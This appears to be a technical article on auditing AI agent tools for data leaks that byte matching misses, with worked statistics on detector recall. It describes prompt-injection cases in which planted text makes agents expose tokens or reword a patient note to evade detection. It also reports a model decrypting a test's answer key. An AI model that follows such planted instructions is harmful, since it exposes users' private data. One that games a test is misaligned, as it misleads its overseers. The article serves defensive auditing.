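# Data leaks through AI agent tools that byte matching misses: encrypted, compressed, hashed and reworded content

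## Sources, sinks and the difference between copied bytes and information

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. The tools are ordinary programs that read files, query databases, search the web and send messages, and many hold their own passwords or access keys. A data leak occurs when information reaches a place its owner did not want it to go, such as a customer's phone number in a web search or a secret key in the text that the model reads.

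One way to look for leaks is to plant made-up values in the files and settings that the tools can reach, run the agent, and search everything that comes out for those values. The search compares bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it finds copies. It can miss a value that a program has compressed, encrypted or hashed, or that the model has reworded, even though someone may still be able to recover the information in each case. To judge an empty search result, an auditor has to know what each kind of transformation does to the data, who could undo it, and which other test would reveal it.

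### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a software company runs a support agent with a tool called `read_ticket`, which fetches customers' messages from the company's help-desk system. Ticket 4471 contains this text:

```
From: Dana Reyes, phone 123-456-7890
The export fails with error 403. I am using the
key acme-Q7xT2mVd9Lp4. Please call me back.
```

An employee asks the agent what is wrong in ticket 4471. The following then happens:

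1. The application around the model sends it the employee's question and a list of the available tools, with a description of each tool and the format of its inputs.
2. The model writes a tool call: the name `read_ticket` and the argument `{"ticket_id": "4471"}`.
3. The application runs the tool. The tool logs in to the help-desk system with its own access token, fetches the ticket and returns the text.
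4. The application sends the model a new request, which contains the original question, the tool call and the tool's result.
5. The model writes an answer for the employee, or it writes another tool call and the loop continues.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially these five steps, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop. Anthropic stresses that the model never runs anything itself. For a tool written by the application's developer, the model receives the description of the inputs and the returned result, but not the tool's code. It therefore cannot directly see what `read_ticket` did with its token or which other files the program opened. Text also accumulates in the model's context, which is everything the model can read when it writes. Dana Reyes's phone number enters the context at step 4 and can appear in the arguments of a different tool several calls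 later.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The agent's application sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments to the program that hosts the tool, called a server. The MCP project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released the current version on July 28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

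According to the Model Context Protocol's base specification, servers that communicate with the application over standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment, the set of values a program inherits when it starts. A secret can therefore be within a tool's reach without appearing in any file. A tool's result can contain text, images, audio, links or structured data, and the protocol's specification of tools recommends returning structured data as text as well. Error messages can also carry data to the model, since applications should pass it a tool's errors so that it can correct its call and try again. Data can leave through a tool's arguments too, and the specification advises applications to show these to the user before the call, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration".

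### Source, sink and flow

A *source* is a place the audited data comes from, such as ticket 4471, the environment variable that holds the help-desk token or the arguments of the tool call. A *sink* is a place where the data would matter if it arrived, such as the model's context, the agent's reply or a message to an outside service. A *flow* exists when what appears at a sink depends on what was in a source.

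Some security researchers use "source" and "sink" differently. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracks hostile text through agents, so its sources are untrusted web pages and emails, and its sinks are sensitive actions such as sending mail. In an audit for leaked data, the source holds the value that needs protection.

To trace a value, the auditor replaces it with a *canary*, a unique made-up value, so that any copy found elsewhere must have come from that source. The number 123-456-7890 is easy to read in an example, but it is a bad canary because it also appears in many forms and manuals. A long random string is much better. When a piece of the canary turns up at a sink, the auditor records a *witness*: the piece of the source, the matching piece of the sink, and how they matched. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, an audit tool built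 around such records. This kind of tool, a *byte-matching detector*, reports a flow only when it finds the source's bytes, or a simple decoding of them, at a sink.

The *receiver* is whoever could turn the arriving data back into information. It may be the model, the user, another tool or an outsider, and it isn't necessarily the first to handle the data. If `read_ticket` returned the phone number encrypted, the model could pass it to a web service without being able to read it, and the service's operator could read it if they held the key.

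### Dependence without a copy

Computer scientists defined information flow as dependence long before AI agents existed. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) defines information as flowing from one class of data to another whenever information in the first affects the value of information in the second. Denning's example is one line of code: if *a* equals 0, set *b* to 0. If *b* starts at some other value, anyone who looks at it afterwards knows whether *a* was 0, although the program never copied *a* anywhere. If *b* is unchanged, the observer learns that *a* was not 0, even though the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an *implicit* flow, and she calls a direct transfer of data derived from the source an *explicit* flow.

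The same can happen with the support agent. If it adds a security warning to its reply whenever a ticket contains an access key, a reader can tell whether the ticket contained a key by checking for the warning.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned this idea into a definition of the absence of leaks, which they called *non-interference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing it does with its commands changes what the other group can see. To check this formally, one deletes all of the group's commands from the history of the machine and asks whether the others' view stays the same. Nilizadeh, Noller and Păsăreanu (2018), in *DIFFUZZ*, give a version that compares two runs of one program. Write $p$ for the public inputs, $s_1$ and $s_2$ for two possible secrets, $P$ for the program and $O$ for what the observer can measure. The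 program satisfies non-interference if

$$\text{for all } p, s_1, s_2: \quad O(P(p, s_1)) = O(P(p, s_2)).$$

In words, if changing the secret never changes what an observer sees, nothing has leaked to that observer.

Here the secret is the phone number and the observation is the text that the model reads. A version of `read_ticket` that replaces every phone number with the word "phone" returns the same text whatever the number was, so the number does not flow to the model. A version that masks all but the last two digits returns text ending in 90 for Dana Reyes and different text for most other customers, so some information about the number does flow to the model. A search for the whole number finds nothing in either case.

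The words "for all" in the definition matter because one pair of secrets that produces different observations proves a flow, but a pair that produces the same observation proves very little. In Denning's example, the values 1 and 2 for *a* leave *b* unchanged, and only a comparison with 0 exposes the dependence. The observation also has to include everything the observer can measure. Nilizadeh and colleagues looked for leaks through running time, memory use and response size, where the text itself might be harmless. An agent's model may also write different words on two runs with identical inputs. The equation then has to hold for the probabilities of the possible outputs, which makes it harder to check than for the deterministic programs that Nilizadeh and colleagues assumed.

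No useful agent satisfies non-interference everywhere. A support agent's replies, for example, have to depend on the tickets. Denning handles this with a relation that lists which classes of information may flow into which others. An auditor needs a similar list of the source and sink pairs between which dependence is forbidden. The employee may well be entitled to see Dana Reyes's number, but no query sent to a public search engine should depend on it.

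### What it takes to read the data back

For an audit, the useful way to compare transformations is by what a receiver needs to undo them. The table does this for the support ticket.

| Class | What appears at the sink | What reading it back requires | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | `123-456-7890` | Nothing | The number |
| Encoding | `MTIzLTQ1Ni03ODkw` | The right decoder, here for Base64 | The number |
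| Compression | Binary data in which the digits may no longer appear | The right decompressor | The whole ticket |
| Encryption | Bytes that look random | The key | The number |
| Hashing | `2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130` | A list of guesses that includes the number | Which guess was right |
| Rewording | "The digits one to nine in order, then a zero" | Understanding | The number |
| Summary | "The customer pasted an access key into the ticket" | Understanding | That there was a key, but not its value |
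| Change of behaviour | The agent moves the ticket to the queue for exposed keys | Knowledge of when the agent does this | That there was a key |

Encoding and ordinary lossless compression keep all of the information and use no secret, so anyone who recognises the format can reverse them, including an auditor. Encryption also keeps all of the information, but only someone with the key can recover it. An auditor without the key can see that something left but cannot show what it was.

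A hash function turns data into a number that nobody can simply convert back. The hash in the table comes from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, which used the same fictional phone number to show that the same input always produces the same hash. The receiver can therefore recover the phone number by hashing one candidate after another until a result matches. Ten digits allow at most ten billion candidates, which is few enough to try, but a long random access key allows far too many. The same hash function can therefore expose the phone number in a ticket and protect the key beside it. The FTC objects to companies that treat hashed data as anonymous, because data is anonymous only if nobody can ever connect it to a person again.

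Rewording has no decoder. The phrase in the table contains no digits, but any reader can reconstruct the complete phone number from it. Language models routinely produce text like this without anybody intending to hide anything, because people often use them to summarise and rephrase.

The appearance of data is a poor guide to its class. A Base64 string in a log may contain plain text, a compressed file or an encrypted one, and a reader has to try decoding it to narrow this down. Programs also combine transformations. A tool that compresses a ticket will often encode the result, because the JSON messages that MCP uses hold text, not raw bytes. To recover the ticket, the receiver must undo the layers in reverse order and have whatever each one requires.

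The last row is the limiting case, in which nothing derived from the ticket's wording reaches the sink and the source only changes what the agent does. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a leak. An outsider gives the agent a page that mixes genuine private records with invented ones and asks it to clean up the page. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but it refuses to delete the genuine entries, which identifies them. On an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion services, the method reached a leak rate of 34.7 percent despite an existing defence in which a language model checks for privacy violations.

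A log of the agent's actions does not settle such cases. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content derivation, in which one text is a transformation of another, from causal dependence, in which a step would have gone differently without some earlier input. A log can record that the model received the ticket and then moved it to a queue, but it can't show whether the model would have moved the ticket anyway, because that run did not happen. Finding out takes other methods, such as a differential test, which repeats the task with a different value in the source, or labels that mark the data's origin and stay attached whatever form the data takes.

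### Accidents, planted instructions and dishonest tools

Many leaks happen without an attacker. Shim and colleagues review a series of studies in which agents disclosed too much during routine tasks, sometimes through clicks and page navigation alone. Instructions to protect privacy reduced these disclosures but did not eliminate them. The support agent could leak data this way by pasting Dana Reyes's whole message, including the key, into a web search for "error 403".

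Leaks can also start when someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a support ticket, which anyone can write. Tan and colleagues describe the result as a "confused deputy", in which a tool that isn't malicious uses its legitimate access to follow instructions that an outsider wrote, for instance by reading an access token and returning it "for debugging". The planted text can also specify how to transform the data. In a test case from Cai and colleagues, a web page contains a hidden request to include a confidential patient note in a research memo, rewritten in an analyst's style instead of quoted. The resulting memo reports the patient's cancer and treatment but contains no exact piece of the hidden text.

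Finally, the leak may be built into the tool. The model cannot inspect the tool's code, and the description supplied with the tool is weak evidence of what it does. The Model Context Protocol's specification requires applications to distrust notes describing a tool's behaviour unless they trust the server that supplied them.

The search for canaries works the same way whether a leak is accidental or deliberate, but finding none is weaker evidence against a deliberate leak. Accidental leaks mostly involve formats that programs use anyway, so trying the standard decoders has a fair chance of finding them. Someone who leaks data on purpose can choose any transformation, including encryption with a key that the auditor will never see.

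## Running a byte-matching audit and reading a clean result

Tan and colleagues built SandScope to vet MCP servers before anyone adopts them, and it shows how a search for canaries works in practice. The first version appeared in January 2026, and a revised version from June recognises more kinds of altered copies. Finding a canary is easy to interpret, but interpreting a clean result takes some arithmetic because it depends on how common leaks are, which kinds the detector can recognise and whether the test triggered them.

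### How SandScope looks for a leak

An audit of one server goes through six steps:

1. SandScope plants a different canary in each kind of source: environment variables, files in a folder prepared for the test, and the arguments of the tool calls. The values have to differ because a tool that repeats its own argument has told the model nothing new, while a tool that returns an environment variable may have exposed a password.
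2. It starts the server. If the tool can run as WebAssembly, a portable program format, SandScope confines it to a sandbox with access to selected variables and one folder, and blocks its network connections by default. Otherwise SandScope runs the server unmodified and exchanges ordinary MCP messages with it. This does not contain a hostile program, so Tan and colleagues advise adding a separate sandbox such as Docker.
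3. It calls the tools. SandScope prefers tools whose names and descriptions suggest reading, listing or debugging, and it skips those that seem to write, delete or execute things. It fills in the arguments from each tool's declared input format: a canary for a text field, the path of a planted file for a file path, a small constant for a number.
4. It extracts the text that a model would probably see. This includes lines that begin with a marker such as `PROMPT:`, fields named `prompt` or `messages`, and the text values in a structured result. To reduce noise, SandScope drops very short values and fields that look like metadata, such as status codes and identifiers.
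5. It cuts each source into pieces: the whole value, the beginning, the end and samples from the middle.
6. It searches the extracted text for each piece. It searches the text as it stands, with separators removed, and after decoding from Base64, hexadecimal or ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Every match becomes a witness.

Removing the separators lets the search find the access key from ticket 4471 even if a tool prints it as `acme Q7xT 2mVd 9Lp4`. The decoders also let it find the key if it is Base64-encoded.

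### Copies that the search can miss

SandScope can find partial leaks because it searches for pieces, but it tries only some of the possible pieces. As an invented example, suppose a detector searches for a whole 48-character canary, its first 12 characters, its last 12 and its middle 12 (characters 19 to 30). A tool that returns characters 2 to 29 has leaked 28 consecutive characters unchanged, but the detector reports nothing because the output doesn't contain any of the four search strings in full. In a long file, the gaps between sampled pieces can be much wider.

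An auditor can close this gap by searching for every run of 12 consecutive characters in the canary. A 48-character canary has only 37 such runs, and searching for all of them finds every verbatim fragment of 12 characters or more. Shorter runs would find smaller fragments but match more often by coincidence. If a canary consists of random characters from an alphabet of $a$ symbols, a piece of length $k$ will appear by chance about $m/a^k$ times in $m$ characters of random text. With 62 letters and digits and 100,000 characters of output, the expected number of chance matches is about 0.007 for a four-character piece and less than one billionth for an eight-character piece. Real text is less random, which is another reason to make canaries long and unlike ordinary words. In tests of the January version, Tan and colleagues saw a false alarm of this kind when a short token occurred by chance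 in harmless output.

In the same tests, the January version also missed a secret when the tool returned only its beginning, and one in a field that the noise filter had dropped. The June version still filters out metadata. An auditor with the complete record of MCP messages can search that too, but will get more irrelevant matches.

Inferring a data flow from similar text predates AI agents. In *An Efficient Black-box Technique for Defeating Web Application Attacks*, Sekar (2009) used it against attackers who type fragments of commands into web forms. The established defence, *taint tracking*, marks untrusted input and keeps the mark as the program copies the data. This requires modifying the program and often slows it to half its normal speed or less. Sekar's alternative, *taint inference*, treats the program as a black box and compares its inputs with its outputs.

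Sekar allowed for small changes. For an input $s$ and an output $t$, the method looks for the stretch $u$ of the output that is cheapest to reach from $s$ by inserting, deleting and replacing characters. It then divides that cost, $ED(s,u)$, by the cost $D(s)$ of deleting the whole input:

$$TD(s,t) = \min_{u \text{ in } t} \frac{ED(s,u)}{D(s)}$$

A verbatim copy scores 0, and a score of 1 means that no part of the output is closer to the input than an empty string. Sekar counted scores up to 0.3 as matches, with stricter limits for short inputs. Suppose a tool prints the key from the ticket as `acme-Q7xT**Vd9Lp4`. If replacing a character counts as one deletion and one insertion, masking two of the 17 characters makes four edits, and the score is 4/17, or 0.24. Taint inference would count this as a match, while a search for exact runs of 12 characters would find nothing. SandScope, which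 Tan and colleagues call deliberately simpler than taint inference, has no such measure of closeness.

Sekar tested the method on five web applications, where it blocked all 21,416 malicious database queries in a standard test set and raised no alarms on about 3,800 legitimate requests. It worked because web applications usually leave most characters of their input unchanged. Sekar warned that the method could miss many flows in applications that transform their input extensively, and advised against using it there. It would also miss data that a program stored and retrieved later, unless the marks were stored too. Both warnings apply to agents, which routinely reword text and may keep notes between sessions.

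### What the tests of SandScope covered

Tan and colleagues first tested SandScope on 30 controlled programs, of which 18 leaked and 12 did not. It found 16 of the leaks and raised no false alarms. Its *recall*, the share of leaks it found, was 16/18, or 0.889.

Both missed programs imitated a beacon, malicious code that contacts an outside controller. SandScope records signs that a program intends to use the network but does not follow everything the program sends, so the misses reflect a route that it watches only partly. The test set contained no encrypted, compressed, hashed or reworded data, so neither the misses nor the recall of 0.889 measures how well SandScope recognises data altered in those ways. Its recall there is probably close to zero, because it searches only for source bytes and a few decoded forms.

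A second test did involve altered data. SandScope detected all seven versions of a planted value:

| Version of the value | What found it |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Exact search |
| Beginning and end | Exact search |
| End only | Exact search |
| Split up by separators | Removing separators |
| Base64 | Base64 decoder |
| Hexadecimal | Hexadecimal decoder |
| ROT13 | ROT13 decoder |

This test confirms that the components work, but it can't show how SandScope would handle a format it has no decoder for. The January version had no Base64 decoder and missed a Base64 leak that the June version would catch. Recall depends on both the detector and the transformation, so a perfect score on seven chosen transformations is weak evidence of how well SandScope would detect an eighth.

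Tan and colleagues then tested SandScope on 100 popular repositories related to MCP. SandScope could not resolve nine of them. Of the other 91, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start and six failed during calls, which left 35 for a brief first scan. When SandScope ran these again with arguments chosen for each tool, 33 completed the test and 12 produced a total of 60 witnesses.

Of the 100 repositories in the study, 12 had a witness, 21 ran without one, and 67 never completed the second test. Summarising this as "12 of 100 leaked" is less careful because readers could wrongly count those 67 as clean.

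Not all of the 12 are security problems, either. One server returned a planted environment variable to the model in plain text, which would be serious if the variable held a real password. Another repeated one of SandScope's own arguments in an error message. The argument did reach the model's context, but in normal use the model would have written it.

The 21 repositories without a witness also need a closer look. SandScope infers what tools should be able to do from their descriptions. For 14 of the 33 servers that completed the second test, the descriptions suggested outgoing network traffic, but SandScope observed none. These tools might have needed a login, particular arguments or an outside service. For four other servers, SandScope observed network activity that the descriptions hadn't suggested. Descriptions can therefore help an auditor list what a test failed to exercise, though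 the list may be incomplete.

When a detector that catches some leaks finds none, that is some evidence that there were none. How much depends on the detector's recall and on how common leaks were to begin with. Tan and colleagues write that "absence of a witness is not evidence that no flow exists", which goes slightly too far if taken literally.

### The chance that a clean tool still leaks

Suppose 20 percent of tools leak, and a detector catches 47.5 percent of the leaking tools and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 tools, 200 leak, and the detector catches 95 of them and misses 105. The 105 missed tools and the 800 tools that don't leak all get a clean result. So 11.6 percent of the tools with a clean result (105 of 905) leak.

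The audit has reduced the chance of a leak from 20 percent to 11.6 percent. That is a useful reduction but a long way from clearing the tool. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of tools that leak, $r$ is the detector's recall and $f$ is the share of harmless tools that it flags by mistake, then

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

If the detector has no recall at all and no false alarms, the formula returns $\pi$: the audit has changed nothing.

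The starting figure of 20 percent is close to the 19.8 percent that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*. They analysed the source code of 10,655 MCP servers without running them. The 1,317 they flagged were 12.4 percent of all the servers, and the higher figure is their share of the servers that contained private information. They checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192.

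This number may not suit every audit, because most of the flagged servers wrote credentials or personal data to logs or consoles, which is a problem but doesn't necessarily send anything to the model. The two rules for private data that reached a tool's result, an outside request or another external output matched at most 53 servers, or 0.8 percent of those with private information. If the audit concerns only such flows and 0.8 percent is the right starting figure, the chance of a leak after a clean result is about 0.4 percent, not 11.6 percent. The true share could also be higher than Yan and colleagues found. They report no false negatives, but their sample included only flagged servers, so it could not have contained any.

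At the other extreme, SandScope found witnesses in 12 of the 33 servers that completed its second test, or about 36 percent. With that share as the starting figure, the chance of a flow after a clean result from the same detector would be 23 percent, though some of those flows are harmless repetitions of an argument. Because the result depends so heavily on the starting figure, an auditor who quotes a probability should always state the figure used.

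### Why recall has to be measured for each class

The 47.5 percent in the example could describe a very good detector. Suppose that it catches 95 percent of leaks that are copies or simple encodings, and none of the leaks that involve encryption, compression, hashing or rewording. If each group makes up half of all leaks, the overall recall is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.475.$$

With a different mixture of leaks, the same detector has a different recall:

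| Copies and simple encodings, as a share of all leaks | Overall recall | Chance that a clean tool leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18.5% |

All three rows assume that 20 percent of tools leak. The auditor rarely knows which row applies, and someone hiding data on purpose decides which one applies.

Separating the classes also shows what a clean result has ruled out. If 100 of 1,000 tools leak only copies or simple encodings, and another 100 leak only content the detector can't recognise, the 905 tools that pass the audit include five from the first group and all 100 from the second. The chance of a simple leak has fallen from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. The chance of a leak the detector can't recognise has risen slightly, from 10 percent to 11 percent, because the audit removed only tools from the first group. Reporting only the combined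 chance of a leak, 11.6 percent, would hide both changes.

The mixture of copied and altered leaks varies widely across published results. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) used 200 hand-labelled outputs from agent systems, and exact matching found 88 of the 100 that disclosed sensitive information. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested groups of cooperating agents with three detection methods. A search for canaries produced 8 percent of detections, a search for structured data such as identity numbers produced 10 percent, and a language model that judged whether a text revealed something private produced 82 percent. These are shares of what the methods flagged, not of all leaks, and any false alarms by the model would inflate its share. Even so, exact matching could find far fewer than 88 percent of leaks in systems like those *AgentLeak* tested.

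Cai and colleagues report recall in the way an auditor needs it. Their detector, NeuroTaint, combines text matching with comparisons of meaning and questions about cause and effect. They tested it on 200 scenarios in which hostile text influenced an agent's action, and grouped the scenarios by the evidence needed to find the flow:

| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint's recall |
|---|---|---|
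| Exact canary | 15 | 1.000 |
| Matching text | 45 | 1.000 |
| Several matching fragments | 15 | 1.000 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 0.882 |
| Effect on the agent's decision | 40 | 0.925 |
| All scenarios | 200 | 0.935 |

Overall recall was 0.935, but the detector scored perfectly on the easiest classes, and most of its misses were in one harder class. The overall figure also depends on how many scenarios of each kind Cai and colleagues included. By their grouping, a detector that only compared text would have lacked the main evidence in 125 of the 200 scenarios, so its overall recall could have been as low as 37.5 percent even with no mistakes on the other 75.

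### Whether the test set off the leak

A detector that can recognise a transformation will still find nothing if the leak doesn't happen during the test. For example, `read_ticket` might expose its access token only when the help-desk system returns an unusual error, so sixty calls with valid ticket numbers would not reveal the leak.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited test can miss. They trained language models to memorize made-up 16-character secrets and then to refuse various requests for them. For each of 48 pairs of a secret and a trained model, they tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 of the pairs, the model output the secret at least once.

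Because the researchers had results for all 4,096 prompts, they could calculate what a smaller audit would have found. An auditor who picked 256 prompts at random would, on average, have missed every leak in 41 percent of the 30 leaking pairs. Most of these failures came from 13 pairs for which seven or fewer prompts produced the secret. If only one prompt produced it, the auditor would have needed to try 3,892 prompts for a 95 percent chance of finding the leak.

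These secrets were in the models, not in files that a tool could read, but the same sampling arithmetic applies to tool calls. If 256 randomly chosen prompts produce no leak, as many as 46 of the 4,096 could still leak, at 95 percent confidence. That is about 1 percent of the prompts, which may be good enough when leaks are accidental but is less reassuring if an attacker can search for a prompt that works.

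Batch size also changed the verdict for one pair. Feng and Stiller found one leak when they processed prompts in batches of eight and none when they processed them one at a time. An auditor should therefore record the model version and settings along with the prompts.

An auditor can combine these sources of error by multiplying the success rates of each step. If a test triggers 60 percent of leaks and the detector recognises 47.5 percent of those, the audit finds 28.5 percent of all leaks. If 20 percent of tools leak, a tool with a clean result then has a 15.2 percent chance of leaking, compared with 11.6 percent if the test triggered every leak.

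### How many planted leaks are enough

To measure recall for a class, the auditor builds harmless test tools that leak canaries in that form and counts how many the detector finds. Suppose that it finds all 30 of 30 Base64 leaks. The miss rate could still be above zero. If the detector missed 10 percent of such leaks, it would get through 30 independent trials without a miss with probability $0.9^{30}$, or 4.2 percent. That is unlikely enough to reject a miss rate of 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The exact limit $m$ comes from

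$$(1-m)^{30} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

Zero misses in 30 trials supports a miss rate below about 10 percent. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A limit below 5 percent requires 59 trials without a miss, and a limit below 1 percent requires 299.

The trials have to be independent, and running the same program 30 times with the same canary is closer to one trial than to 30. The auditor should vary the canary, its length, its position in the output and the program that produces it. Random variation still won't cover a format that nobody thought to include.

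When the detector misses some of the planted leaks, the auditor needs a range for the true recall. For small samples, the familiar formula (the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors) works badly. Applied to SandScope's 16 out of 18, it gives a range from 74 to 103 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for such cases, among them the Wilson interval. With $\hat p$ for the observed share, $n$ for the number of trials and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, the interval is

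$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 16 leaks caught out of 18, the Wilson interval puts recall between 67 and 97 percent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends this interval for small sets of yes-or-no results. The range accounts for chance in a sample of 18 leaks like those tested. It does not apply to compressed or reworded data, because the sample contained none.

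The auditor should also measure recall on examples that weren't used to build the detector. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes a detector based on a list of forbidden phrases, which researchers compiled by reading 144 outputs from a multi-agent system. The paper notes that the detector is complete on those outputs "by construction" and doesn't treat this as a general guarantee.

### Wording the report

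An audit report needs a third category besides "pass" and "fail", because otherwise every untested possibility has to go under one of those two. A transformation that the detector can't recognise belongs in the third. Feng and Stiller similarly use three verdicts and mark a case "unknown" when a check is incomplete. Even their "safe" applies only to the prompts they tried and the forms of the secret they searched for.

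If the auditor used several detectors, the report should give their results separately. *PrivDrift* (2026), a study of secrets that users reveal in conversation, lists the leaks found by text matching alone and those found after a language model reviews the remaining answers, because the model can make mistakes.

For the support agent, the findings could read as follows:

> In one of 60 runs, `read_ticket` returned the complete canary from the environment variable that holds the help-desk token, in an error message that the model could read. Each run used a different ticket containing a canary access key, and the auditors found none of the 60 keys in the agent's web searches. They looked for verbatim runs of eight or more characters, keys split up by separators, and keys encoded in Base64, hexadecimal or ROT13. In separate trials, the same detector found all 30 planted leaks of each of these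 five kinds, which supports a miss rate below about 10 percent for each kind, at 95 percent confidence. The detector cannot recognise keys that the agent or a tool has compressed, encrypted, hashed, reworded or summarised. The auditors did not run `close_ticket`, because it changes customer records, and they did not test tickets with attachments or record network traffic that the tools sent directly. The audit supports no conclusion about leaks in these forms or by these routes.

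## Where transformed data can surface and who can read it

The gaps described above include attachments and network traffic that the tools sent directly. An auditor can identify such gaps only after listing the routes that data could take. To help choose a test for each route, the auditor can then ask whether the data could arrive there, perhaps in an altered form, and whether anyone there could read it.

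### Listing the routes

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) represents each run of an agent as a graph with one arrow for every transfer of information. Each arrow is labelled with the sender, the recipient, the type of information, the person it is about and the terms for sharing it. In one scenario, a user called Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. The assistant searches her calendar and email for the manager's contact details, and the results also include fertility appointments. The message to the manager may be harmless, but the model has still read about the appointments.

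Ngong and colleagues ran 62 such scenarios with seven models. Depending on the model, the final message disclosed something inappropriate in 24 to 40 percent of scenarios. When they counted every transfer, they found violations in 82 to 94 percent of scenarios, most often in the user's instructions or a tool's response. With GPT-4.1, a keyword search found violations in 61 percent of scenarios and a language model judge found them in 92 percent, although false alarms by the judge may explain some of that gap.

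A graph records which transfers happen, but the auditor also needs to know which ones should happen. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a table with a row for each private fact and a column for each tool. A cell contains 1 if the tool needs the fact for its purpose and 0 if it doesn't. For the support agent, Dana Reyes's phone number would have a 1 under a tool that schedules calls and a 0 under web search. Each fact's entry also lists other ways of expressing it, so a detector can look for more than the original wording.

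Hu and colleagues tested nine agents this way. The agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing made-up business tasks, but they often gave tools more information than needed. When a fact did not belong, they included it about 51 percent of the time in internal tickets and about 35 percent of the time in handoffs to another team. The extra information often went into free-text fields, probably because their format doesn't limit what an agent writes.

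For most agents, the list of routes will look something like this:

| Route | First receiver | Who might read the data later | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results and error messages | The model | Anyone the agent writes to | Messages between the application and the tool |
| Arguments of a second tool | That tool | The tool's operator | The same messages |
| Messages between agents | Another agent's model | That agent's tools and users | The software that coordinates the agents |
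| Stored memory | The memory store | The model, in a later session | The store, and the context of later sessions |
| Answers, files and links | The user | Anyone the user forwards them to, or the operator of a linked site | The complete answer and every file |
| Requests to outside services | The service's operator | The public, if the service publishes them | Network traffic from every tool |
| Logs | Log storage | Administrators and anyone else with access | The log files |

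### Whether the receiver can read it

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* separates arrival from reading in its notation. Write $y$ for the result of running the agent, $o$ for the part of it that an attacker can observe, and $V$ for the sensitive items that the attacker can recover. Then

$$o = \text{Obs}(y), \qquad V = \text{Ext}(o).$$

The first function describes the route, and the second describes the receiver. Two receivers can recover different things from the same $o$. If `read_ticket` returns Dana Reyes's phone number encrypted, $V$ is empty for the model but contains the number for anyone with the key.

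The next table applies this to the transformations from the support ticket, assuming the receiver has the complete data and recognises its format.

| What arrives | Model without a code tool | Model with a code tool | User | Operator of another tool or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text, such as Base64 | Often, if it is short | Yes | Yes, with a decoder | Yes |
| Compressed data | Rarely | Yes | Yes, with ordinary software | Yes |
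| Encrypted data | No | Only if the key is within reach | Only with the key | Only with the key |
| Hash of a phone number | Rarely | Yes, by trying candidates | Yes, with a program that tries candidates | Yes, by trying candidates |
| Hash of a long random key | No | No | No | Only if they already have the key |
| Reworded text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary | Whatever the summary kept | Whatever the summary kept | Whatever the summary kept | Whatever the summary kept |
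| Change of behaviour | Only if it knows what the change means | Only if it knows what the change means | Only if they know what the change means | Only if they know what the change means |

A "no" means only that the receiver in that column can't read the data. That receiver may still pass it on, so the auditor has to check every later receiver before calling the transfer harmless. Reworded text and summaries don't require this check, because the first receiver can already read them.

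A tool that runs code lets the model read more data, because the model can use it to decompress a file or test a list of candidate phone numbers against a hash. Encryption protects data from such a model only while the model can't get the key. The news site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answers to a test it was taking, using a publicly available key. If a company gives its agent a code tool after an audit, the auditor should recheck the table.

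### Tool results and error messages

Everything a tool returns can enter the model's context, so every return value is a sink. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, built a program called MCP-BiFlow on this principle. It reads a server's source code without running it, and works in four steps:

1. It finds the code that handles each tool. This is harder than it sounds, because servers register tools and direct calls to them in many different ways.
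2. It labels values by origin. One label marks data from the arguments of a tool call, and the other marks content that the server obtained elsewhere, such as a web page, a file or another program's output.
3. It follows the labels through assignments, data structures and function calls. From the arguments it works forward to sensitive operations such as shell commands, and from each return value it works backward to find where the content came from.
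4. It discards paths on which a check in the code removes the danger. Where the code is ambiguous, a language model helps to decide.

This approach suits altered data because the labels follow a value through the program even when its form changes. If `read_ticket` encoded its access token before returning it, an analysis like this could still connect the returned value to the token, provided that it had a label for the token and could follow the value through the encoding function. It would miss Denning's implicit flows, because labels pass to values that the program copies or computes from labeled data, but not to values that depend only on which branch ran.

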